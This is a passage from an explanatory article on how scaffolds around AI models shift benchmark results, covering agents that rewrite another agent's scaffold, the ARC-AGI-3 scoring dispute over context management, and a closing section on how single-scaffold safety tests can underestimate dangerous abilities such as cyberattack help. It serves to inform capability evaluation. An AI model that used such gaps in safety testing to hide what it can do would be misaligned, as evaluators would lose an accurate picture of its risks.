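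The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features, and kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end instead of after every sprint. In a project to build music software, which took about four hours and $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the model does reliably alone. This agrees with the break-even condition for revision, because a check finds fewer faults as first answers improve but costs the same.

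The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold drastically, but the simpler version did not match the original's results, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. These trials were informal, and the model sometimes changed along with the scaffold, so they are better evidence for this method than for the value of any part.

### Scaffolds that models write

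If each new model makes some parts of a scaffold obsolete, an agent could redesign the scaffold. In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrote the scaffold of another agent, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The coding agents could not change their own scaffolds, unlike in some self-improvement experiments.

The coding agent could read records of earlier runs, edit the prompts, tools and code, and test a new version up to eight times. It could not change the model or see the final test questions. The table shows averages over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the coding agent, in the setup with the highest overall average.

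| Task | Original scaffold | Rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need several steps) | 7% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, with Wikipedia) | 61% | 73% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 60% | 64% |
| MATH | 87% | 86% |

The scaffold helped where the model needed information or actions from outside. The original GAIA agent had no tools, so adding even basic ones could make a large difference. On GPQA and MATH, scores stayed flat even when Ursekar and colleagues allowed up to 32 tests instead of eight. Those scores seem to be limited by what the model can work out, which a better scaffold can't easily change.

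Some gains carried over to stronger models. The best scaffold for the retail tasks was designed around GPT-4.1 mini, but it also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to 81% and GPT-4.1 from 55% to 79%. This is further evidence that a good scaffold can help a strong model as much as a weak one. However, the scaffold that raised GPT-4.1 from 15% to 22% on GAIA lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 26% to 21%.

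A change that improved results on one task could also worsen them on another. In a separate test, the coding agent added a tool that verified answers in several steps. Accuracy rose by 5.75 points on GAIA but fell by 17.8 points on SimpleQA, where the extra steps interfered with answering simple questions. More elaborate agents also gained less. The best improvement on GAIA was 11.5 points for a basic agent and 6.9 points for one that already had more tools and a longer prompt.

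In a trial on 89 command-line tasks, the coding agent rewrote an established open-source scaffold that used Claude Haiku 4.5. The best version solved 33 tasks, up from 27. Another version fixed a bug that had caused 11 of the original crashes, and crashes fell from 41 to 27. More runs finished, but other changes broke tasks that had worked before, so this version still solved only 27 tasks. The gain of six tasks is weak evidence because Ursekar and colleagues ran each version only once, on the same tasks the coding agent had used to improve the scaffold.

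The coding agents also varied little in what they tried. After the first round, more than half of their attempts edited prompts, even though the agents could rewrite the whole program. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on editing prompts when more ambitious changes fail.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level a model solves, the score is

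(human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1% for that level. Thinking is free, since only actions that change the game count.

The score therefore depends on how many actions a model takes, not only on how many games it solves. A model that solved every level but needed 26% more actions than the human on each would score about 63%. At the test's release, every leading model scored below 1%.

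The games require a loop because the model has to act and then see the result. Each call is independent, so the scaffold also has to carry the history forward. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets the model choose what to record in its notes. A second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between calls in a form that outsiders can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long history with a shorter version.

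OpenAI had argued for such features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own scaffold, which retained its reasoning and used compaction.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | With the provider's context management |
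|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the table, switching from the standard scaffold to context management added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Switching from Sol to the newer Astra added 55 points with the standard scaffold and 62 with context management. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI produced the 38.3% in its own scaffold and ARC Prize produced the 99.9% with its adapter. OpenAI may also have started from a different baseline, since the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a threefold gain, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%.

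Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different scaffolds as well as different models. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. With the standard scaffold, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol, so the model had improved, but by less than the comparison suggested.

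Astra's better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A model that has to rediscover a game's rules from sparse notes uses tokens to repeat work it has already done. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the standard scaffold with reasoning at the maximum. Retained reasoning can't fully explain that difference, because there would have been little or none to retain. Access to a fuller history of the game probably explains much of it.

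Whether the model's "real" score is 62.7% or 99.9% depends on what counts as part of the model. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system around it. In a test with Duke University, a hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, would exclude scaffolds like that. He accepts general settings that every customer can switch on and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

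By that standard, both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The standard scaffold compares companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows what customers of OpenAI's service can get. The loop of acting and observing is still outside the model, but part of the memory has moved into the product, where outsiders can no longer read it as they could a scaffold's notes.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

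The choice of scaffold has more serious consequences in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A developer may release a model because it failed such a test. Safety testers therefore need to know what the model can do in a scaffold that suits it, and a test that uses only the model's first answer can greatly underestimate this.

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely hit an exact word count on its first try but almost always did after revisions with exact feedback, so a single-pass test of this harmless task would have measured an ability close to zero. The danger of a similar error is greatest on tasks where the person trying can easily tell whether they succeeded. An attacker breaking into a computer, for example, can verify each attempt and needs only one of many to work.

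A first answer also can't show whether a model would look up a missing fact, recover from an error or keep track of a project for hours. Longer tests can miss these abilities too if the scaffold restricts the model. Arjmandi's runs with deepagents might have solved more tasks without the 20-minute limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol played far better once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

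OpenAI raised Sol's score without further training, by changing settings in the program around the model. A safety test run before such a change could underestimate what the same model can do afterwards. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* accordingly treats a score from one scaffold as an estimate that holds only for that scaffold.

Testers could try several scaffolds and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. This would be unfair on a leaderboard, because it compares many attempts with one. It is more reasonable in a safety test, since an attacker can also try several. In *ReCreate*, the best single scaffold missed 37 (20%) of the 184 issues that the model solved with at least one of the five scaffolds. The combined figure is still only a lower limit on what the model can do, as Kinniment and colleagues warned about their own agents in 2023.

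None of these experiments measured dangerous abilities, so they can't show how large the underestimate would be for a cyberattack or a weapon. The established coding scaffolds gave similar success rates, which suggests that a tester who uses a good one may not miss much on ordinary programming. The results on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3 show that testers can't assume the same for other work.

Testers can also overestimate a model if they take its results with a specially built scaffold as a sign of general ability, as the 97.1% and 0% for Opus 4.6 show. But a model doesn't need general ability to be dangerous. An attacker could build a scaffold for one kind of system and break into it even if the scaffold fails on every other kind.
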